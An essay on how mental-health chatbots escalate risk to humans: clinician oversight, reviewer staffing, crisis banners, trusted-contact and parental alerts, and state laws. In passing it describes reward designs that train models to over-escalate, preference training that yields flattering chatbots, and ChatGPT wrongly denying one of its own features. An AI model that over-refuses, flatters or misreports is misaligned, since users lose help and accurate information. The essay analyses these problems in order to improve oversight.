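To learn when to escalate, trainees need pairs of similar cases that call for different responses, such as one student who skips lunch because she has an exam and another who skips it because she is terrified of gaining weight. They learn little from patients who obviously need an ambulance or obviously don't. Anthropic gives a related example in a call for research proposals, where advice on diet and exercise may be fine for most people who want to lose weight but harmful for someone with a history of disordered eating. Anthropic asks for tests that measure both too much compliance and too much refusal.

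This kind of practice might help beyond the cases in the training set. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 with new data on relationship advice, the model flattered users half as often as its predecessor in those conversations, and it also improved on other subjects. Nobody has shown the same effect for escalation, and excessive caution might spread to other cases just as easily.

Teaching escalation is difficult because experts disagree most about borderline cases. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), another Sword Health project, had four psychologists rate the same simulated therapy conversations. The correlation between any two psychologists' rankings ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

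Developers have to turn such disagreements into a single label, and their method affects how cautious that label is. In the Sword Health safety test, one psychologist's concern was enough to label a message risky, so a model trained on labels like these would learn to be as cautious as the most worried rater. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid missing danger, but it also lets one rater's mistake decide the label. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, independently of the others, three raters will together flag 14% of them and five will flag 23%. The test used five raters for some patients and three for others, so the same message could be labeled safe or risky depending on how many people read it.

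Developers could instead train the model to predict how many experts would escalate. The chatbot should probably escalate if four out of five would, but it could ask another question if only one would.

### Rewards that punish only misses

Even with perfect labels, a model would learn to over-escalate if the grader penalized only missed cases. Suppose the grader deducts 50 points for a missed case and nothing for an unneeded escalation. If p is the probability that a case needs escalation, carrying on has an expected penalty of 50p and escalating has none, so the model scores best by escalating whenever p is above zero. If the grader also deducts one point for each unneeded escalation, the model's threshold returns to the 2% given by the threshold rule.

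The penalty works only if the training set includes enough harmless conversations in which the model could incur it. Training sets probably contain a far higher proportion of crises than real use does, because a random sample would contain hardly any. Suppose a certain phrase is 20 times as common among people who need help as among people who don't. If half the people in the training set need help, someone there who uses the phrase has a 95% chance of needing it. If only 0.15% of real users need help, the chance is 2.9%. A gentle question is still sensible at 2.9%, but a model that has learned to assume 95% may tell the person to call an ambulance. Developers can correct for this if they know roughly how common crises are among their users, which is a good reason to make estimates like OpenAI's.

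Rewards can also push a model towards under-escalation. People often like replies that agree with them, so training on their preferences can produce a chatbot that never raises an unwelcome subject. Anthropic tested its models on old conversations where an earlier Claude might have been too agreeable, and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5. It attributes much of the difference to training that encouraged Haiku to push back. Anthropic had reduced this pushback in Opus because users sometimes found it excessive in testing. The student might prefer Opus's manner even if Haiku's pushback is what would get her to see a doctor.

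### Granting independence in stages

A trainee typically begins by watching, then works while a supervisor watches, then works alone and reports afterwards. Supervisors grant independence task by task, and may trust a trainee to treat anxiety long before trusting the same trainee to decide that a suicidal patient can go home. An AI system could progress in the same way. At first it might only suggest escalations for a clinician to approve. Later it might offer a doctor's appointment without approval, but a human would still review every decision not to act after someone mentioned suicide.

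The developer would need a lot of evidence before removing that review. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of the people who need help, reviewers would have to check about 300 such people and find no misses. If 0.15% of users need help, finding 300 of them would take a random sample of about 200,000 users. Checking only the users whom the system flagged would be much quicker, but it wouldn't reveal any misses, because those are the people who needed help and weren't flagged.

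A trainee also remains the same person from year to year, whereas companies replace their models every few months, and the new model may be worse at this particular task. In Anthropic's September tests of long conversations about suicide, run without the system prompt, the older Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of conversations and Fable 5.1 in 60%. The margins of error overlap, so Fable 5.1 may be no worse, but there is no sign that it is better here, even though it is generally the more capable model. A clinic that had let Opus 5 work without review should start Fable 5.1 under supervision.

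## Clinicians supervising AI systems

A clinic that puts an AI system under supervision has to decide which conversations a clinician will read, and whether to read them before or after the patient sees the replies. Health services with few professionals have faced a similar problem with lay counsellors, who have no clinical qualification but learn to deliver one standardised therapy. A supervisor reviews their cases, and they follow fixed rules about when to refer a client to someone more senior. For instance, a counsellor whose client mentions suicide would call the supervisor without first trying to judge how serious the risk is.

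This can work very well. In Harare, Zimbabwe, lay health workers offered six sessions of problem-solving therapy on benches outside clinics. Chibanda and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 24 clinics, with 573 patients, to offer either this therapy or improved usual care. Six months later, 14% of the patients offered the therapy had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of those offered improved usual care. In Goa, India, Patel and colleagues (2017) added six to eight sessions with a lay counsellor to the usual care of people with fairly severe depression. After three months, 64% were in remission, compared with 39% of those who had usual care alone. The Goa counsellors met every week to rate recordings of one another's sessions.

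Both trials tested therapy and supervision together, so they can't show how much the supervision contributed. They do show that people with little training can treat depression when their job is narrow and someone more qualified is available for the hard cases.

AI can also be one step in this kind of escalation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes ASHABot, a chatbot for Indian community health workers with only a few weeks of training. If it can't answer a worker's question, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer.

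Most of the difficulties in supervising a chatbot come from the number of clients it has, which may be a million. A lay counsellor has few enough clients for a supervisor to hear about all of them.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental health problems, and read everything it wrote during its first trial. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned each to Therabot or a waiting list.

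Symptoms improved significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups, after both four and eight weeks. Among people with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by about six points in four weeks with Therabot, compared with under three on the waiting list. Users rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after they were sent and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* says that Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist who co-developed Therabot, monitored all the messages himself. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct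 replies, such as those giving medical advice. If about 100 people used the chatbot and sent the reported average of 260 messages each, staff intervened roughly once for every 900 messages. Someone reading every message would rarely need to step in, but 15 safety concerns among 100 users is still a lot for a service to handle.

A team read the conversations of everyone who used Therabot in the trial, so the results apply to a chatbot under human supervision. Heinz told MedPath that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care. He was still testing the idea in August 2026, when VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reported that he hoped a chatbot could guide patients through exercises their therapist had set.

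### Approval before advice

Therabot's staff could correct a bad reply only after the user had read it. Guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) tested by Vedadi and colleagues, is designed to withhold medical advice until a physician has reviewed it. The chatbot asks about symptoms and history but may not offer the patient a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment. A second AI program checks each message for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the chat, the system writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

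A group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as AMIE under the same restrictions. Actors played 60 patients, each of whom talked once with AMIE and once with someone from each human group. More experienced physicians then oversaw the cases without knowing who or what had done the interview, and other physicians rated the results.

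| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First-choice diagnosis was right | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overseeing physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans. Physicians don't normally interview patients without sharing their opinion, and the ones in the study hadn't been trained to do it. The patients were also actors, and Google's parent company paid for the study.

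Overseeing AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But it isn't clear how much the physicians added. Their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Raters thought the physicians had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases.

Oversight improved safety more than those figures indicate. Physicians often added a more urgent level of care that the draft had left out, and they corrected invented details. In one case, AMIE's note omitted pain in the upper right abdomen and so understated the possibility of an inflamed gallbladder. The physicians could catch such a mistake because they had the transcript, which most supervisors of trainees do not. However, they complained that the system gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient themselves.

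Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, have since tried AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. This version did discuss possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen, ready to stop it, but none had to. Physicians spoke to patients about the content three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct a date. With only 100 chats, the share that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The researchers excluded patients who came about their mental health because nobody had validated AMIE for that.

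The clinicians who later saw these patients were supposed to read the transcript or a summary first, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had the chance. A clinic that treated this step as human review would wrongly count about a quarter of its patients as reviewed.

### Reading everything, flagged conversations or a sample

Some services have a clinician check every reply. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. Alan's general practitioners must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. Developers can also review the text afterwards. *Safety and User Experience* reports that in a trial of the chatbot Woebot, a review of all the AI-generated text found no failures of the chatbot's technical safeguards. But *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson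 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that human oversight was limited and plans for crisis referral were mostly underdeveloped.

Reading only the transcripts that software flags takes less of clinicians' time. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot of this approach for Spring Health with 125 users. Clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours. None of the ten alerts was serious enough for a telephone call. Some users, for example, had mentioned death in connection with a panic attack or a relative. The false alarms are unsurprising, because the researchers had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts and deliberately made the detector sensitive. But at the same rate, a million users would generate 80,000 alerts in two weeks.

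Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers its patients an AI coach to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports on 352,649 conversations with the coach. A separate AI model checks each message for danger. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Another model scores the quality of every conversation. Clinicians read the safety events first, then a higher proportion of long and low-scoring conversations than of others. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

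Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The flags are useful but far from sufficient, since unflagged conversations usually greatly outnumber flagged ones. Scult and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, and all five have ties to Grow Therapy.

The reviewers found that the system was over-escalating by sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need. The company changed the threshold and reports fewer needless interruptions since then, with no loss in detecting real danger.

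| What clinicians read | What they can catch | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply before it goes out | Any mistake, before it does harm | Mistakes that a tired reader overlooks |
| Every conversation afterwards | Any mistake, but too late to prevent the first harm | The same |
| Flagged conversations | False alarms, and bad replies to danger that the software noticed | Everyone the software missed |
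| A random sample | Common faults of every kind | Rare faults, and most individual people in danger |

Missed cases are hard to find. The detector for the chatbot with a million weekly users flags 151,155 people and misses 120 who need help. Those 120 are about one in 7,000 of the roughly 849,000 unflagged users, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has only a 13% chance of including any of them. A random sample would quickly reveal a common problem, such as a chatbot taking the user's side in every quarrel, which Grow Therapy's reviewers also found. Reviewers looking for missed danger would do better to concentrate on conversations that the detector almost flagged.

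A therapist can also let the patient choose what to review. *AI-assisted therapy* (Sabet-Sharghi, 2026), a psychiatrist's opinion piece, describes asking patients to agree with a clinician on a problem to work on, use an AI tool between visits, and go over the work together at the next visit. This needs no extra staff and lets the clinician correct the AI in front of the patient. But a patient may leave out the conversation that matters most, as trainees do with their supervisors, and the next visit may be weeks away.

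### How many reviewers it takes

Reading those 151,155 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 25,000 hours a week. The table converts this and the alternatives into 40-hour-a-week jobs.

| What clinicians read each week | Conversations | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation per user | 1,000,000 | 4,167 |
| Flags at a specificity of 0.85 | 151,155 | 630 |
| Flags at a specificity of 0.98 | 21,350 | 89 |
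| Flags at 0.85, if the user then says yes to a direct question about suicide | 8,731 | 36 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 4 |

These are minimum figures, because nobody can read distressing transcripts for 40 hours a week. If reviewers managed 25 hours, the 630 reviewers would become about 1,000 and the 89 about 140. Some would also have to work nights, because a flag can't wait until morning. For ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, even the better detector would require about 80,000 reviewers.

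A clinic has a much easier task. With 5,000 patients using a chatbot and the same rates, it would need three reviewers at a specificity of 0.85, but less than half of one person's week at 0.98. Its patients would probably be in danger more often than the general public, so there would be somewhat more flags, but a larger share of them would be correct. Clinics can therefore realistically read every flag, while a large consumer company would first have to reduce false alarms or let software handle most flags.

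### Approving by habit

Even a fully staffed review can fail if reviewers stop paying attention. At a specificity of 0.85, a reviewer who reads 48 flagged conversations a day would go more than two days, on average, between people who need help, and all the other conversations would be false alarms. At 0.98, the reviewer would see about three people who need help each day, which should make it much easier to stay alert. A more specific detector may therefore raise the quality of the review as well as lower its cost.

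Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians approve every AI reply could make care less safe. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. This is plausible, but they did not test it on clinicians reading transcripts, and their company saves money if the argument is right.

The AMIE physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read, so they were not approving drafts by habit. But they knew they were in a study, and each saw few cases. After a year of good drafts they might well edit less, and no one could tell from an approval rate of 93% whether they were reading carefully or hardly at all.

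A clinic could test whether reviewers are assessing cases carefully by occasionally adding an old conversation in which a patient was known to be in danger, and counting how often reviewers miss the danger. It could also ask reviewers to write down what they would do before they see the AI's recommendation. Both checks take time, but an approval alone doesn't show that the reviewer assessed the case.

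### Who is responsible

*How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide in *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, says AI may inform care but clinicians remain accountable for decisions about patients. It warns that clinicians could be at fault for negligent delegation if they hand work to a tool without adequate care. It recommends recording when AI was used and how it affected a decision, because this may be impossible to work out later from the patient's notes. Standards and liability may also vary from place to place, the guide notes.

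This resembles the responsibility of a trainee's supervisor, but a supervisor also has the authority to change or stop the trainee's work. Grow Therapy's therapists have some of that authority, since they can read their patients' conversations and switch off the coach for one patient or all of them. A reviewer who has ten minutes per transcript, has never met the patient and can't alter the chatbot has very little of it. Holding that reviewer responsible for everything the chatbot does would mainly protect the company.

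It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party could have known and changed. If a clinician reads that the anxious student has fainted and approves a reply about meal planning, the clinician should answer for it. If the detector never flagged the student, no clinician had a chance to help her, so the company that built the detector and the clinic that chose it should answer instead. The clinic should also answer, rather than its reviewers, if it gave them more transcripts than anyone could read properly.

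### Matching oversight to the task

Experts disagree about whether a human must always be involved. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues that it depends on the task. He thinks AI could book appointments or give standard information about sleep with little supervision, but would need a lot of supervision to make a definitive diagnosis. Jacobson thinks oversight should depend instead on the evidence that a system is safe and effective, and that no current system has enough evidence behind it to treat a diagnosed condition alone. Arthur Kleinman holds that a human must always be involved, because nobody has shown that AI can evaluate its own work without bias.

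Kleinman gives a good reason for humans to judge how patients fare, but a clinic could accept it without having a human approve every message. It could still follow Barron and let the chatbot send the student a leaflet about sleep unreviewed, while a clinician checks any message telling her she doesn't need a doctor. Barron's approach is harder to apply in conversation, where a question about sleep can turn into one about not wanting to wake up. The system then has to detect that the task has changed, and the Oxford test suggests that most chatbots do this poorly.

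Hank Greely would put the burden of proof on those promoting AI. If they can show that a system works at least as well without a human as with one, he sees no need for a human in its direct use. He also allows that humans might sometimes make the results worse, and the AMIE physicians' edits are a small piece of evidence that they can, at least in diagnosis.

Robert Levenson suggests that AI could also oversee human therapists by reviewing recordings of their sessions for signs of suicide risk they overlooked. If the AI proved reliable, licensed therapists would have a second check on sessions that nobody else reviews now.

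## How consumer chatbots connect people to human help

Clinicians can read the conversations on their clinic's chatbot and phone the patient. The company behind a general chatbot such as ChatGPT usually doesn't know who the user's doctor is or where to send an ambulance. Suppose the anxious student tells one of these chatbots that she wants to die. In its reply, the language model may ask whether she is safe and suggest a helpline. A separate classifier also scans the conversation. If it detects suicidal thoughts, it may trigger a banner listing crisis services or send the conversation to a human reviewer at the company.

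Having two systems helps because one may catch what the other misses. Insel's *Chatbot Safety* describes a check of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for psychological support. Clinicians found 80 high-risk conversations that Ash's classifier had missed, but the chatbot had responded appropriately in 77 of them. Ash's maker ran the check, and the clinicians read only conversations that another AI model had picked out, so there may have been more misses.

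The routes to a human differ mainly in who finds out and how much the user has to do.

| Route | Who learns of the danger | What the user has to do | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number on the screen | Nobody, unless the user gets in touch | Call, text or open a chat | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Message to someone the user has named | One friend or relative | Name the person beforehand | OpenAI, for adults |
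| Notice to a parent | The parent | Keep the account linked to the parent's | OpenAI and Meta, for teenagers |
| Human reviewer at the company | The reviewer | Nothing at the time | OpenAI, before it sends an alert |
| Direct transfer to a counsellor | The counsellor | Agree, and stay in the conversation | None of these companies describes one |

Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wants chatbots to offer warm handoffs to crisis services and navigators who book appointments. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* also recommends that lawmakers ensure chatbots effectively transfer users in crisis. Trials of warm handoffs between human services had mixed results, but a live transfer would at least connect the user to the service immediately.

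Transferring users to helplines would also require many counsellors. If a tenth of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal intent each week accepted a transfer, helplines would have about seven million extra conversations a year.

### Helpline banners

Anthropic shows Claude's users a banner when its classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner offers local helplines from ThroughLine's directory and a safety plan that takes about five minutes to make, from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. Neither the helplines nor Koko receives any of the conversation, so users would have to explain their situation again to someone new. Nobody phones them afterwards to review the plan, although the best evidence for safety plans comes from programmes that included follow-up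 calls.

The banner also appears when a user is worried about someone else or is writing fiction about suicide, according to Anthropic's published protocol. The company would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone. That is sensible for a banner, because users who don't need it can quickly dismiss it. Once shown, the banner does not reappear for about two hours. This spares people repeated interruptions, but someone who gets much worse in that time has to rely on Claude's own replies.

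*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "one-touch" panel in Google's Gemini that lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or visit its website. Once Gemini detects a potential crisis, the option to get help stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also has a milder "Help is available" panel for users who may need information about mental health, so Gemini can respond to some people who haven't mentioned suicide.

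Google's charity is giving crisis helplines $30 million over three years. That would come to about $1.40 for each of the seven million extra conversations.

Companies can't count on crisis banners to appear when users need them. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In another test, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research that found the same pattern as the tests of model accuracy, with chatbots good at spotting distress but often failing to refer people to help. Common Sense Media, which advises parents on technology, credits Claude with providing crisis resources when users signal an emergency, but found that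 it often misjudges when to inform, when to listen and when to refer.

### Whether people use the number

The most useful evidence comes from Koko's earlier peer-support app, where users posted about their problems and answered one another. In Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. The app showed all of them a list of crisis services, then asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely".

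The rest of that half could choose from a menu of common worries about crisis services and read a short answer to each. People who feared that a call would bring the police, for example, could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Reported use was 23% higher in the half with the menu.

This is a promising result for a few sentences of text, and any chatbot could copy the idea. But only 41% of the users answered the later questions, nobody checked whether they had made contact, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. Both groups also saw the list, so we can't tell from the trial whether showing a helpline leads to more calls than showing nothing.

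The trial also casts some doubt on using direct questions to remove false alarms. About a third of the 1,580 users said they weren't in a crisis themselves. Some said the software had made a mistake, and others said they had been writing about somebody else. Yet among those who answered the later questions, 41% of the users who had reported a mistake and 48% of those who had reported writing about somebody else said they had used a crisis service. Some may have wanted advice for a friend, but others had probably denied a real crisis. A chatbot that escalates only when the user confirms a crisis could therefore miss considerably more people than the one in ten assumed in the earlier example.

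Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show them automatically. Insel likewise finds little data to suggest that showing a crisis line is effective, though it has become the standard safe response. Anthropic tells its users that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress, but those studies concern people who got through to a counsellor. There is no good evidence that a crisis-line banner makes the people who see it safer.

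A company may know little about what happens after its chatbot refers someone to human help. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line, but that it is unclear whether she contacted it.

Companies could learn more without monitoring anyone's calls. Claude's banner sends users to a dedicated page of ThroughLine's directory, so ThroughLine could count how many of them choose a helpline. Anthropic could test two versions of the banner, one that answers common fears and one that doesn't, and see which leads more people to choose a helpline.

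### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact in ChatGPT in May 2026. It lets an adult user choose a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works.

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, giving an email address and preferably a phone number. The feature covers personal accounts only.
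2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. Unless the person accepts within a week, the feature stays off.
3. Automated systems look for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
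5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app.

The notice to a trusted contact gives the user's name, explains that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern, and asks the contact to get in touch with them. It doesn't quote the chat, and it warns that the system may have misread the situation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask directly about suicide, listen, offer to call a helpline together, and call emergency services if the danger is immediate. It also assures contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe.

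This protects the user's privacy but makes the handoff less informative. In I-PASS terms, the contact learns that the situation may be serious and gets general advice on what to do, but no summary of what has happened. The student's mother wouldn't know whether her daughter had mentioned pills in the bathroom or a vague wish not to wake up. OpenAI also doesn't describe a step where the contact confirms that they reached the user, so its reviewers may never learn whether the alert was right. A reply button labeled "I've spoken to her" would help, and if nobody pressed it, ChatGPT could check on the user again.

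The warning in the third step may be useful even if no notice follows, because it prompts the user to contact the person directly. It may also lead some users to remove their contact, which they can do at any time.

The review team's small size suggests that few conversations reach it. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had a trusted contact, and OpenAI's detector had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.98, it would flag about 192,000 of those users a week. Reviewing their conversations at ten minutes each would take about 800 full-time staff. A small team could keep up only if far fewer people had signed up, or if the detector had a much stricter trigger, which would also make it miss more people at risk.

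OpenAI told NPR in August that ChatGPT's feature for helping people in crisis had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the journalist, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never received notice of the feature, nor had her editor or several other users. A colleague opened a new account, and ChatGPT didn't mention the feature during sign-up. When she asked about it, ChatGPT at first said that it could see no such feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself when told that the feature was OpenAI's.

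OpenAI responded that Trusted Contact isn't yet available in ChatGPT's voice mode, but said it is working on this. The colleague seems to have been using voice, which may partly explain the confused answer but doesn't explain why ordinary users had never heard of the feature. OpenAI added that in text chats, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up Trusted Contact to users who show suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

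An emergency is a bad time to set up the feature, because the contact has up to a week to accept and the feature does nothing until then. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. In her focus groups, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

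Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone may therefore be reluctant to name a contact. She also doubted that a chatbot could replace a clinician in helping a patient identify the right person. Rottenberg had hidden the extent of her despair from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, so she might well not have named anyone.

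### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, the parent takes the place of the chosen contact. Parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 let parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17 link their accounts. If ChatGPT's systems detect possible self-harm, trained reviewers examine the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI notifies the parents, unless the parents have opted out. According to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025), parents can't read the conversations, and teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time. In a guide from the following month, OpenAI (2025) promised to share only what parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe.

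According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (July 2026), the company alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI. It also gives them expert advice on how to talk about it. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reports that Meta extended its alerts to Facebook in October. Meta is also building a way to alert first responders when someone seems at imminent risk of suicide.

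Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, gave teenagers more control over monitoring. Oman Observer reported in 2025 that a guardian could monitor an account only after the teenager sent an invitation. All these arrangements depend on the teenager's cooperation, because those who most want to hide something can use an account that no parent has linked. Anthropic has no parental alerts because it requires Claude's users to be adults.

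### What California and New York require

Both states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. As enacted, the laws require much less than Trusted Contact provides. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies that offer an AI companion to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when they detect this. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

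California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express any of these to a crisis service. Companies must publish the protocol, which is probably one reason Anthropic has a public document about its protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

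The California and New York laws mainly target companion apps, which must at least refer users to a crisis service. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include ChatGPT. New York's covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters, so a general-purpose chatbot might fall outside it.

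Under both laws, the duty to refer begins when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A student who says she keeps skipping meals, can't sleep and doesn't want to see anyone has expressed neither, so a company could ignore these remarks and probably still comply. In the Oxford test, most chatbots responded weakly to such remarks. Neither law requires a human to review a conversation, notify anyone else or check later whether the user got help.

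California's reports may be hard to interpret because they will count referrals without showing how many people followed them or how many didn't need them. A company that displayed a helpline to everyone who mentioned a bad day would report many referrals and face little risk from a lawsuit. The figures would be much more useful if companies also reported how many users contacted a helpline and estimated false alarms from a reviewed sample.

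### Alerting someone without asking again

Both Trusted Contact and the parental alerts rely on permission that someone gave earlier. OpenAI warns an adult user before it notifies the contact but doesn't ask for consent again. People disagree about whether this is right, and they disagree more strongly when the alert goes to parents, whom the teenager may not have chosen to confide in.

The safety argument is that people in a suicidal crisis are poorly placed to decide whether someone should be alerted. If they believe that others would be better off without them, they will probably refuse, so a rule requiring fresh consent would fail in the most dangerous cases. Choosing a contact in advance lets people decide in a calmer state. OpenAI accepts false alarms on these grounds. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that the company acknowledges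 occasional false alarms but prefers to send the alert.

Privacy advocates can reply that even a notice that doesn't quote the conversation reveals the most sensitive fact in it. If the detector has misread a song lyric, the user has to explain to a worried friend why a company thought she was suicidal. For a teenager, the parent who receives the notice may be the cause of the distress. Letting users choose who is notified avoids much of this problem, and OpenAI could reduce it for teenagers by allowing them to name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

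Therapists also break confidentiality in an emergency, but they usually explain the limits before the patient says anything sensitive. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) point out that chatbot users rarely get such an explanation. Many first use a chatbot for something like programming and only later talk to it about their distress, without having been told who might read the conversation. A short explanation at the start of an emotional conversation would be fairer, although Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots are easy to approach partly because they are informal.

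The last objection is that alerts will stop people from confiding in chatbots. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite research in which 40% of crisis-line callers with suicidal thoughts feared being put in hospital. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots appeal to people partly because they don't judge. Someone who expects an alert may choose her words more carefully or switch to a chatbot that never sends one.

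Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Let b be the share of users in danger who get human help when the chatbot only suggests it, and a the share who get it when the chatbot can also send alerts. If a proportion s of them stop confiding because of the alerts, and so get no help, alerts reach more people overall when

(1 − s)a > b, or s < 1 − b/a.

If alerts double the share who get help, from 10% to 20%, they are worthwhile unless more than half of these users stop confiding in the chatbot. If alerts raise that share only to 12%, losing one user in six cancels the benefit. False alarms would lower the acceptable loss further.

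Trusted Contact is opt-in, so it should discourage few people from talking, because those who dislike the idea can leave it off. That makes it easier to defend than an alert that applies to everyone, and is a good reason to offer it at sign-up. But being opt-in also means it will miss many people who have told nobody else.

Meta's planned alerts to first responders need a stronger justification, because the user would not have chosen the recipient and a false alarm could bring police to the user's home. Helpline counsellors usually seek the caller's agreement before sending emergency services. If Meta first offered a live conversation with a counsellor, the counsellor could find out whether first responders were needed.

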